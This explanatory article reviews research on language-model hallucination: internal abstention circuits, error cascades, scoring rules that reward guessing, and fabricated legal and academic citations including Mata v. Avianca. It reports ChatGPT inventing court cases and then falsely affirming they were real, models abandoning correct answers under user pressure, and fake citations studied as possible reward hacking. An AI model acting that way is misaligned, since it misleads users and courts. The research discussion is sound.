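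Removing a broader signal, computed from the average difference between known and unknown entities, eliminated 61% of the gap in abstention in Gemma but only 7% in Llama. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that one model's internal activity separated fake from real entities almost perfectly, but that intervening on this signal failed to control hallucination.

This also weakens the causal case for the decline-by-default pathway. Lindsey and colleagues steered groups of features, which may match the real mechanism better than steering a single feature, but they too needed unnaturally strong changes.

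### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why models answer unanswerable questions even when the models' internal activity marks them as such. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, on 1,000 questions from each of three collections. The unanswerable questions included some with no definitive answer, some about passages that did not contain the answer, and some that needed a document the researchers had removed.

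Just before each model produced its first token, they took the highest score for any token that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score for any token that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference, or margin, favors answering, and the margin's sign matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. The margin tended to be lower on unanswerable questions, and it distinguished them from answerable ones with a mean AUROC of 0.81. But it was still positive on 27% of unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

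To find the components responsible, the researchers gave every attention head and MLP a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They trained only the dials, leaving the model's weights unchanged, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training in two separate runs, one with pressure to turn every dial off and the other with pressure to turn every dial on. They labelled components that stayed on in the first run commitment-promoting, and those that stayed off in the second abstention-promoting. Together, these components form the commit-abstain circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of all components.

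The components that promote commitment were concentrated in earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a push towards answering builds up first, and the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

Their interventions only partly support this. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components by up to three times cut the rate of false answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate false answers, whereas amplifying the commitment-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated needless abstentions. Changes that large are far outside normal operation, so Che and Li's objection also applies here.

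Removing the commitment-promoting components reduced abstention, although one would expect it to do the opposite. Switches from abstaining to answering outnumbered the reverse by 31.7% to 3.4%. The components also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Removing them lowered AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for random components. They were selected for how differently they act on the two kinds of question, so "commitment-promoting" is a loose label. There is good causal evidence that these components matter, but less evidence for a simple sequence in which a push toward answering is followed by a correction.

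The circuit's activity still helps predict whether the model should answer or abstain. A small classifier that used it was correct on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin, and cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The researchers repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, where the classifier gained an average of 6.3 points on two new sets of questions. This is the best evidence here that such findings carry over to larger models, though these two are probably much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

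The circuit is hard to reconcile with a default of declining, because the early push here is towards answering. Both findings could be right, since they come from different models and different kinds of question. This study covers unanswerable questions, so it doesn't address the Karpathy error, which was a wrong answer to an answerable one.

### After the first wrong token

A language model normally can't delete a token it has generated, so a wrong start affects what follows. If a user asks who directed *12 Angry Men* and the answer starts with "Steven", the next word is much more likely to be "Spielberg" than "Lumet", even though Sidney Lumet directed the film.

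*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) found that the first token of a hallucinated passage is far easier to detect than the later ones. The model spreads its probability over more alternatives at the first token, while later tokens follow fairly predictably from the wrong start.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave trivia questions to 16 open models, supplied the first token of the correct answer, and let the models finish. On answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Supplying a random first token lowered accuracy. The share corrected was between 40% and 50% in all but the three weakest models. The models in the 40% to 50% group include two with over 70 billion weights, so the effect does not disappear with size in the range tested.

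The correct token reveals part of the answer, so a correction doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. Often the model had stored it, since the models could also solve most of the corrected questions by writing out their reasoning. A correct first token also doesn't always lead to a correct answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title, edited the models' internal activity and recovered the right first token in 83% to 93% of failures, but only 31% to 38% of the full answers were correct.

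Errors can also build up across the sentences of a long answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked successive claims by Qwen3 models of different sizes. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the model with 8 billion weights, the ratio was 1.71. Part of this increase arises because 74% of the smallest model's claims were unsupported even after a supported one, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. But the difference between the two probabilities also grew, from about 6 to about 21 percentage points, which shows that errors clustered more in larger models even though these models made fewer errors overall.

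Errors could cluster because some passages cover harder facts. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested whether one error causes the next, using 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and built further claims on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and had the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

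Replacing the model's first mistake with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much as correcting it did, and when the researchers asked the questions afresh, the models got only 2 of 111 right. These results suggest that the first mistake was not simply keeping the model from stating facts it knew. Sadi and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in errors, which their experiment cannot separate: any replacement may break a chain of claims that the original mistake supported, or some of the later errors may have been independent fabrications that a new beginning happened to make less likely. The questions concerned rare facts, which models tend to learn poorly. Trivia questions are more likely to involve facts that a model has stored but failed to produce.

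### How wording and earlier text affect recall

The name used in a question can determine whether a model retrieves a fact. Che and Li asked Gemma 2 2B questions that used either an entity's common name or a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. When they replaced the model's whole internal state at the alias with its state at the common name, they recovered almost all of the difference, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. The choice of name therefore affected how the model processed it, but that one feature does not explain the difference in accuracy.

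Earlier conversation can have a larger effect. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) selected questions that a model answered correctly when worded two different ways. A simulated user then contradicted the model, insisted on a particular false answer and cited an authority until the model adopted that answer. Llama 3.2 3B did so for 300 of 313 questions. For 46 such cases, the researchers asked the same final question after different versions of the conversation.

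| Text before the final question | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation, including the false answer | 16 |
| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| No earlier conversation | 41 |

The weights were the same each time, so the model still had the fact, but the earlier text had made it harder to produce. This is good causal evidence about behaviour, though the study did not look inside the models.

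The effect is also far from universal. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were too small to rule out chance. Six larger models, with up to 120 billion weights, gave 79 correct answers out of 87 with the conversation retained and 75 out of 87 in a fresh one. The wording of the pressure also mattered. When the researchers replaced the original script with twelve independently written ones, three models adopted the false answer 13 to 29 percentage points less often on average.

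Discarding the conversation is a poor remedy, because it may contain something useful. Dutta and colleagues tested asking the question again without the earlier text whenever an answer changed. This reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set of questions where the user's correction was genuine, correct answers fell from 163 in 200 to none.

### What familiarity leaves out

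False familiarity explains why a model might invent a paper by a famous researcher. It does much less to explain the advice to walk to the car wash. Cars, washing and 50 metres are all familiar, so no unknown name triggers an abstention, and abstaining would be unhelpful anyway. The PGGB question is an intermediate case. A stronger unfamiliarity signal might have made the model answer "I don't know", but the model would need to do more than recognise the letters to work out that the answer depends on where the user saw them.

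Models can sometimes infer unstated facts. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Its features for pre-eclampsia were active, although the prompt never mentioned this dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. The inferred condition therefore affected the answer. Known-entity features track whether a name is familiar, so they can't explain why a similar inference fails in the car wash example.

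## Factual quizzes: how scoring rewards guessing

When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, it sensibly replied that the letters can mean different things depending on context, but then offered its invented expansion as one of the most common meanings. An earlier Claude model suggested the nonexistent "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", according to *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture by Kalai.

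Pretraining can explain why a model invents a name for an unfamiliar acronym, but post-training is supposed to correct such errors. ChatGPT also came close to asking for the missing context when it added its caveat. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because most tests reward guessing.

### Right-or-wrong scoring

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p, while saying "I don't know" or asking what the user meant scores zero. A guess therefore never has a lower expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also prove that if some answer in a finite list earns the point, the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, because at least one answer must have a positive chance of being right.

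For example, if a model has no information about the birthdays of 3,650 people and guesses a date for each, it will score about ten points on average and make about 3,640 false statements. If it answers "I don't know" every time, it will make no false statements but score zero and rank last.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks for real software. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a score of 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply, such as an admission of ignorance, but 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Automatic graders can add to the problem, because they tend to prefer longer answers and often miss subtle mistakes, as *On the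 Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out.

Ranking models by accuracy can also be misleading. In a newer run of SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini only 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8%, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which left the remaining 63.2% unanswered. The researchers then told both models to make their best guess because errors would not be penalized. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower in the first test because it abstained more, not because it lacked knowledge.

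GPT-5-mini was mostly right to abstain. When it stopped abstaining, its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so about nine in ten of the added answers were wrong.

In their plain-language summary, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They argue that developers use the scores to choose training data, algorithms and the version to release, so behaviour that raises accuracy tends to survive. Developers could still reward abstention in their own training, whatever public leaderboards measure.

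### How sure a model should be

A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering. This is greater than zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so the model should answer only if

p > t = L/(1 + L)

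The table applies this threshold to one answer that is 60% likely to be right and another that is 80% likely.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Giving partial credit for abstentions has the same effect. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention t and an error 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is above t. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L, which is the original scheme.

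Penalties for errors are an old idea, and Anthropic already uses a penalty of 1 in its own factual tests, where the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which reproduces part of Anthropic's model card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was right on 60.1% of 100 hard questions written by people and unsure on 12.9%. The remaining 27.0% were wrong, for a net score of about 33. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would have scored about −21.

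No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry. Horokh and Rizzo point out that the same error, such as a wrong birthday, may be harmless in casual conversation but dangerous if a hospital needs the date to check a patient's treatment. Artificial Analysis (2025), announcing its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, argues that attempts that might fail can be useful when writing new software. If a program fails its tests, little is lost beyond the time needed to try again.

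How sure a model should be before answering depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer, so choosing that threshold partly requires understanding the situation. If a test hides its penalty for wrong answers, the model has to guess the threshold. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. Some exams for people already state their scoring rules, such as India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, where candidates are told that wrong answers lose marks.

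### Stating the rule in the question

To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system returned the first answer if they agreed and "I don't know" if they didn't.

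In the table, each cell gives the score without this consistency check and then with it. The scores are points per 100 questions.

| Model | Rule hidden, no penalty | Rule hidden, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
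| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

With the rule hidden, the share of wrong answers is the first column of scores minus the second. The check cut this share from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5. It also withheld some right answers, which lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who judged the check by accuracy alone would reject it.

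With the rule stated, the check improved every score, including accuracy. Withholding answers is pointless when errors aren't penalized, so in that condition the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers instead. The accuracy gain therefore shows that a second answer can be useful under either rule, but not that models can withhold answers without losing accuracy.

Stating the rule also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 points and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, so it had been withholding many correct answers.

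The models adjusted too little when the penalty for wrong answers was larger. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so fewer than 75% of their attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered many questions they should have left blank. The check improved their scores at these penalties too.

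These results show which systems each scoring rule would favour, but not whether changing leaderboards would lead developers to build more cautious models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell an assistant how sure it should be before answering, so a model that relies on a stated rule would still have to infer the stakes in ordinary use.

### Knowing the most and bluffing the least

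*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that penalises errors, is now widely reported. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote it for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Models answer without a search tool. They are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance or asking for more context is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

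Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources and to remove ambiguity. For example, the draft "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A question like "What does PGGB stand for?" would need similar revision. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether models guess when they lack a fact, but it reveals little about whether they notice missing context. Models make many errors even on these questions, which were written to be complete, so hallucination doesn't require missing context.

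Another language model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question whose answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If N is the number of questions, c the number correct and i the number incorrect, the three main measures are:

- accuracy = c/N
- net score = 100 × (c − i)/N
- hallucination rate = i/(N − c)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. It can't be compared directly with SimpleQA error rates, which are shares of all questions or of attempted ones.

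When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting shared the top accuracy of 39% with Grok 4, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. It was wrong on about 49% of all questions, so its net score was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, at 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the measure.

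Scores are now much higher. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Progress since 2025 is probably greater than the increase in scores, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

These two figures also show how often Fable 5.2, the leading model, gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Of the 21% it did not get right, about 57% were therefore wrong answers, and the rest were abstentions or partial answers. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between about 51% and 63%.

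Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion weights, is third at 8%. Small models have generally learned fewer facts, but a model can recognise a gap in what it has learned without being able to fill it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline to answer, while a model that has learned some has to work out whether it has learned enough.

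The Gemini 4 models' low hallucination rate doesn't make them the most knowledgeable. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, at different effort settings, and the lowest of these is 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, a Gemini model that got more than about 66% of the questions right would have scored above 64, so neither can have got more than about two-thirds right.

Which kind of model is better depends on how harmful errors are. Suppose a cautious model gets 60% of questions right and 1.6% wrong, a hallucination rate of 4%. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, it scores 58, behind Fable 5.2's 67. With a penalty of 3, it scores 55, ahead of Fable's 43, and with a penalty of 9, Fable's score falls to −29. Fable might abstain more if the prompt stated these penalties, so this comparison applies only to the answers it gave under the existing prompt.

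The same split appeared earlier in 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the release of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model ranked first in accuracy but 15th in avoiding hallucination. The June 2026 blog post *Bigger models are not the way* listed hallucination rates of 28% for the open model GLM-5.2, 48% for Fable 5 and 86% for GPT-5.5. Jackson and colleagues had already found that larger models tend to recall more facts but don't consistently hallucinate less.

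### Does reasoning training make models guess?

Developers train reasoning models by having them write out intermediate steps and rewarding them when a grader accepts the final answer. If the grader gives no credit for abstaining, this training directly rewards guessing, even without a leaderboard.

Some early results seemed to fit this explanation, but reasoning training doesn't have to produce a model that always guesses. OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. It reported that o3 made more claims than its predecessor o1, including more correct ones and more false ones. On SimpleQA, o4-mini almost never abstained. But GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released a few months later, abstained on most of the same questions.

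Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The two Gemini 4 models moved in the opposite direction, making very few wrong guesses. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning training, because the models also differ in size, data and other post-training.

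Fable 5.2's results at different effort settings are more informative about reasoning itself, because they come from one model.

| Effort setting | Accuracy | Net score | Implied share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% |

With more reasoning effort, the model gave slightly more right answers and no more wrong ones. This suggests that longer reasoning doesn't by itself make this model guess more, although it doesn't show what effect the training had. Longer reasoning didn't reduce guessing much either, since the model still gave wrong answers to close to 57% of the questions it didn't get right. Writing out steps helps with letter counting, but it can't recover a date the model never learned.

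Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2025 preprint that even when a model can search, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds no clear answer.

### Whether incentives are the whole cause

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that better scoring cannot eliminate hallucination in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Because a transformer always computes a next token, they conclude that it has no way to withhold an answer. They also hold that its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text rather than knowledge. On this view, "I don't know" is just another learned pattern, and rewards can make it more frequent without connecting the model to the facts.

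Their alternative is a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and makes the model abstain if a claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their experiments.

A transformer must output tokens, but those tokens can spell out "I don't know", so the argument that it cannot abstain is weak. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of questions under one prompt and on 1.5% under another. It doesn't matter that abstention is a learned pattern, as long as the model abstains on the right questions. Researchers have also found familiarity signals inside models, which is evidence that models have some internal information about what they know.

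Ackermann and Emanuilov's doubt that models can tell which questions those are is better supported. The negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 show that stating the incentive wasn't enough for four leading models. Training with such penalties might work better, but the experiment changed only the prompt. The Licensing Oracle shows that an external check can be enough where a database covers the subject, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

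Kalai and colleagues' theory traces hallucinations to pretraining, so they don't claim that scoring is the only cause. Against claims that hallucination is inevitable, they argue that a system can abstain, as with the calculator and database. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* takes a middle position. It holds that basic limits and imperfect data guarantee some hallucination, and that rewards for guessing amplify it.

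None of these arguments establishes how much incentives contribute. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the effect of incentives from the effect of missing knowledge. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to capture. Naboulsi asked twelve versions of open models, from before and after various stages of post-training, 900 questions that call for supporting sources. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had none. A model is unlikely to know of a correct source for the last two types, but the honest answers would differ because a source exists for one type and not the other.

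The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also increased fabrication in the post-trained models, but not in the base models. A simple scorer that used only surface features of citations, without checking whether the sources existed, rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

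We would expect this if training had rewarded answers for looking well supported. But before collecting the data, Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be greatest where fabrication is most tempting, and it wasn't. The results could also come from ordinary instruction-following, since a model that has learned to do as users ask will try to supply citations on request. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven". To settle the question, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with different rewards for abstaining and compare how often they fabricate.

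## Invented court cases and references

The most famous fabricated citations are the ones ChatGPT gave a New York lawyer in early 2023. His client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it came after the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers answered that bankruptcy had "tolled", or paused, the two-year period, and they cited supporting court decisions, several of which did not exist. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge's ruling on the lawyers' conduct, describes how the fake decisions got into the filing.

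Steven Schwartz, who did the research, normally practised in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He first told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant". ChatGPT made general remarks about the treaty and bankruptcy law, then asserted that a bankruptcy filing does pause the limitation period, but it cited no cases. When Schwartz asked for supporting case law, "specific holdings in federal cases" and "more cases", the chatbot, in Castel's words, "complied by making them up".

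None of these prompts included the question of whether any court had ruled this way. Avianca's lawyers argued that Mata had cited no existing authority for the point. If none existed, the model should have abstained. The questions without a source in Naboulsi's test put models in the same position.

The most elaborate invention was Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts. It starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight. It names three real judges, one of whom sits on a different court. Castel called the decision's legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented decision, Petersen v. Iran Air, cites itself as a precedent.

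### Why asking the model again failed

Schwartz tried to check the Varghese citation on a lookup site and found nothing, but he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access. He found two of ChatGPT's other cases in his firm's database. After Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the decisions, the court ordered Mata's lawyers to provide copies, and they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

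He also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case and whether the others it had provided were fake. It replied that they were all real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. It is unclear when he asked, because his statements to the court conflicted. The first implied that the answer had reassured him before he submitted the material, while the second put the exchange after the court had threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the cases were fake. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

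The failed lookup was informative because a database of decisions exists independently of the model. ChatGPT's second answer came from the same weights as the first, so whatever made Varghese a plausible case to write about also made "yes, it is real" a plausible reply. Schwartz's question referred to the cases "you provided", which suggests that he asked it in the same conversation. That would have made a false confirmation more likely, because the model was continuing text that already presented the cases as genuine. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested would have been more useful, because two independent attempts to name a supporting case would probably have produced different inventions.

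Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to every judge whose name appeared as the author of a fake opinion. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for research. The lawyers' main offence was standing by the cases after others had failed to find them.

### Why references are easy to fabricate

A legal citation has a fixed format. "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" refers to a 2019 Eleventh Circuit decision at page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. Castel looked up what appears at the locations given in ChatGPT's invented citations, and his findings show which parts of the format the model had learned.

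| Invented case | Its supposed citation | Real decision there |
|---|---|---|
| Varghese v. China Southern Airlines | 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | J.D. v. Azar (D.C. Cir. 2019) |
| Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp. | 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | Gibbs v. Maxwell House (11th Cir. 1984) |
| Miller v. United Airlines | 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | Greenleaf v. Garlock (3d Cir. 1999) |
| Petersen v. Iran Air | 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | United States v. ISS Marine Services (D.D.C. 2012) |

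Castel identifies the real contents for nine such citations. He gives the year of the real decision for eight of them, and all eight match the invented year. The invented court matches the real one in five of the nine. Publishers number the volumes in sequence, so the volume number largely determines the year, and a model can learn this from other citations. But no rule determines which case starts on page 1153. In Kalai and Vempala's terms, the link between volume and year is systematic, and the link between a page and a pair of names is arbitrary.

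Some of the invented citations contain parts of real ones. Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines is a real Supreme Court decision in volume 516 of the United States Reports, but ChatGPT placed it in volume 516 of the Federal Reporter, with a different court and year. It also kept the volume number, 330, but changed the series for a bankruptcy case, In re BDC 56. Two examples can't establish how the model produced these citations, but it appears to have memorized parts of them and filled in the rest with plausible details.

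A reference also has several elements, and an error in any of them makes it wrong. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each of five elements right, independently, it would get the whole reference right only 59% of the time. This may be part of why models fabricate references even to well-known works.

Scientific references also combine a regular form with arbitrary content. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a study of fake references that had got past reviewers and editors. The fakes were on topic and correctly formatted, with plausible dates and the names of real researchers. Models don't seem to be copying these fakes from one another. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models 50 passages for which someone had already published a fabricated reference.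 The models rarely reproduced any part of that reference, and the ones they fabricated were generally new.

### Counting fake citations in court

Many similar cases have followed Mata. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about hallucinated material, which contained 1,352 cases in April 2026. By 10 October it had grown to 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill. Fortune (2026) reported in May that such cases had risen from two or three a month before Charlotin began the list to around five a day.

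These figures from Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* cover decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content, usually a fake citation but sometimes another kind of AI-generated argument. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough for inclusion, although Charlotin makes some exceptions. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

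In a recent Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief containing AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. A New York federal judge imposed a much larger penalty, ordering a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.

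Charlotin's list is good evidence that fabricated citations still reach courts and cause trouble. It can't show whether models are getting better or worse, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. Suppose they filed 1,000 AI-assisted briefs one year, 10% of them with fake cases, and 20,000 the next, 1% with fake cases. The number of briefs with fake cases would double from 100 to 200 even though the rate fell. Courts and opposing lawyers have probably also become more alert, which would raise the count without any change in the filings. Decisions also lag behind the models, as when the Delaware judge ruled on a brief from the previous year.

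The biomedical study that CIDRAP describes found a fabrication rate of 16.7 per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 papers of other types. The rate rose steeply in 2024, about when one would expect papers written with language models to start appearing. But the rate is per published paper, not per AI-assisted paper, so it also rises as more authors use AI. The researchers mention paper mills and changes in journal indexing as other possible causes.

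### Legal research tools and newer models

An obvious remedy is to connect the model to a database of real cases. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches for relevant documents and puts them into the context window before the model answers. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested RAG products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions and compared them with GPT-4 on the same questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

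UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* notes that the legal tools did better than GPT-4 but still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. These rates include nonexistent authorities, misused authorities, and plain legal errors. Because the tools start from real documents, fabrication probably accounts for only a small part of these rates.

Magesh and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025, and people still quote its figures, but they describe products from 2024. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls it foolish to use these figures against vendors now, because both specialist tools and general models have become much better. It also dismisses as foolish the idea that retrieval, reasoning or agents have eliminated hallucination, and notes that most vendors have stopped promising this.

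The evidence of improvement is more direct for academic references. In 2023 Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews and then tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for *The shelf life of LLM findings*, a re-examination of 50 well-known results. Both models rarely fabricated a citation, though some other recent models still did. In a commentary on the work, also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the fabrication rate for the best current models as at or approaching zero.

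Easier questions can't explain this large change, because the prompts were the same. But the change doesn't extend to every kind of reference. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their references, and only 31.8% were correct in every detail the researchers checked. Results differed about tenfold between models, so the choice of models explains some of the conflict with Queen and Zou.

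The tasks also differed. A model writing a literature review can choose what to cite and stay with famous works that appear many times in its training data. A model that has to supply a reference for a particular biomedical passage has less choice. The biomedical researchers also tested the models without web search, which a user of a current assistant would often have. The two results are compatible if current models cite well-known literature reliably but still guess when someone asks for something specific and obscure, which is roughly what Schwartz asked for.

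### Real cases that do not support the point

Avianca's lawyers said they could not find most of the cases in Mata's filing, and that the few they did find "do not stand for the propositions for which they are cited". Castel agreed on both points. Of the authorities that existed, he found only one that supported the point it was cited for, and another that did so in part.

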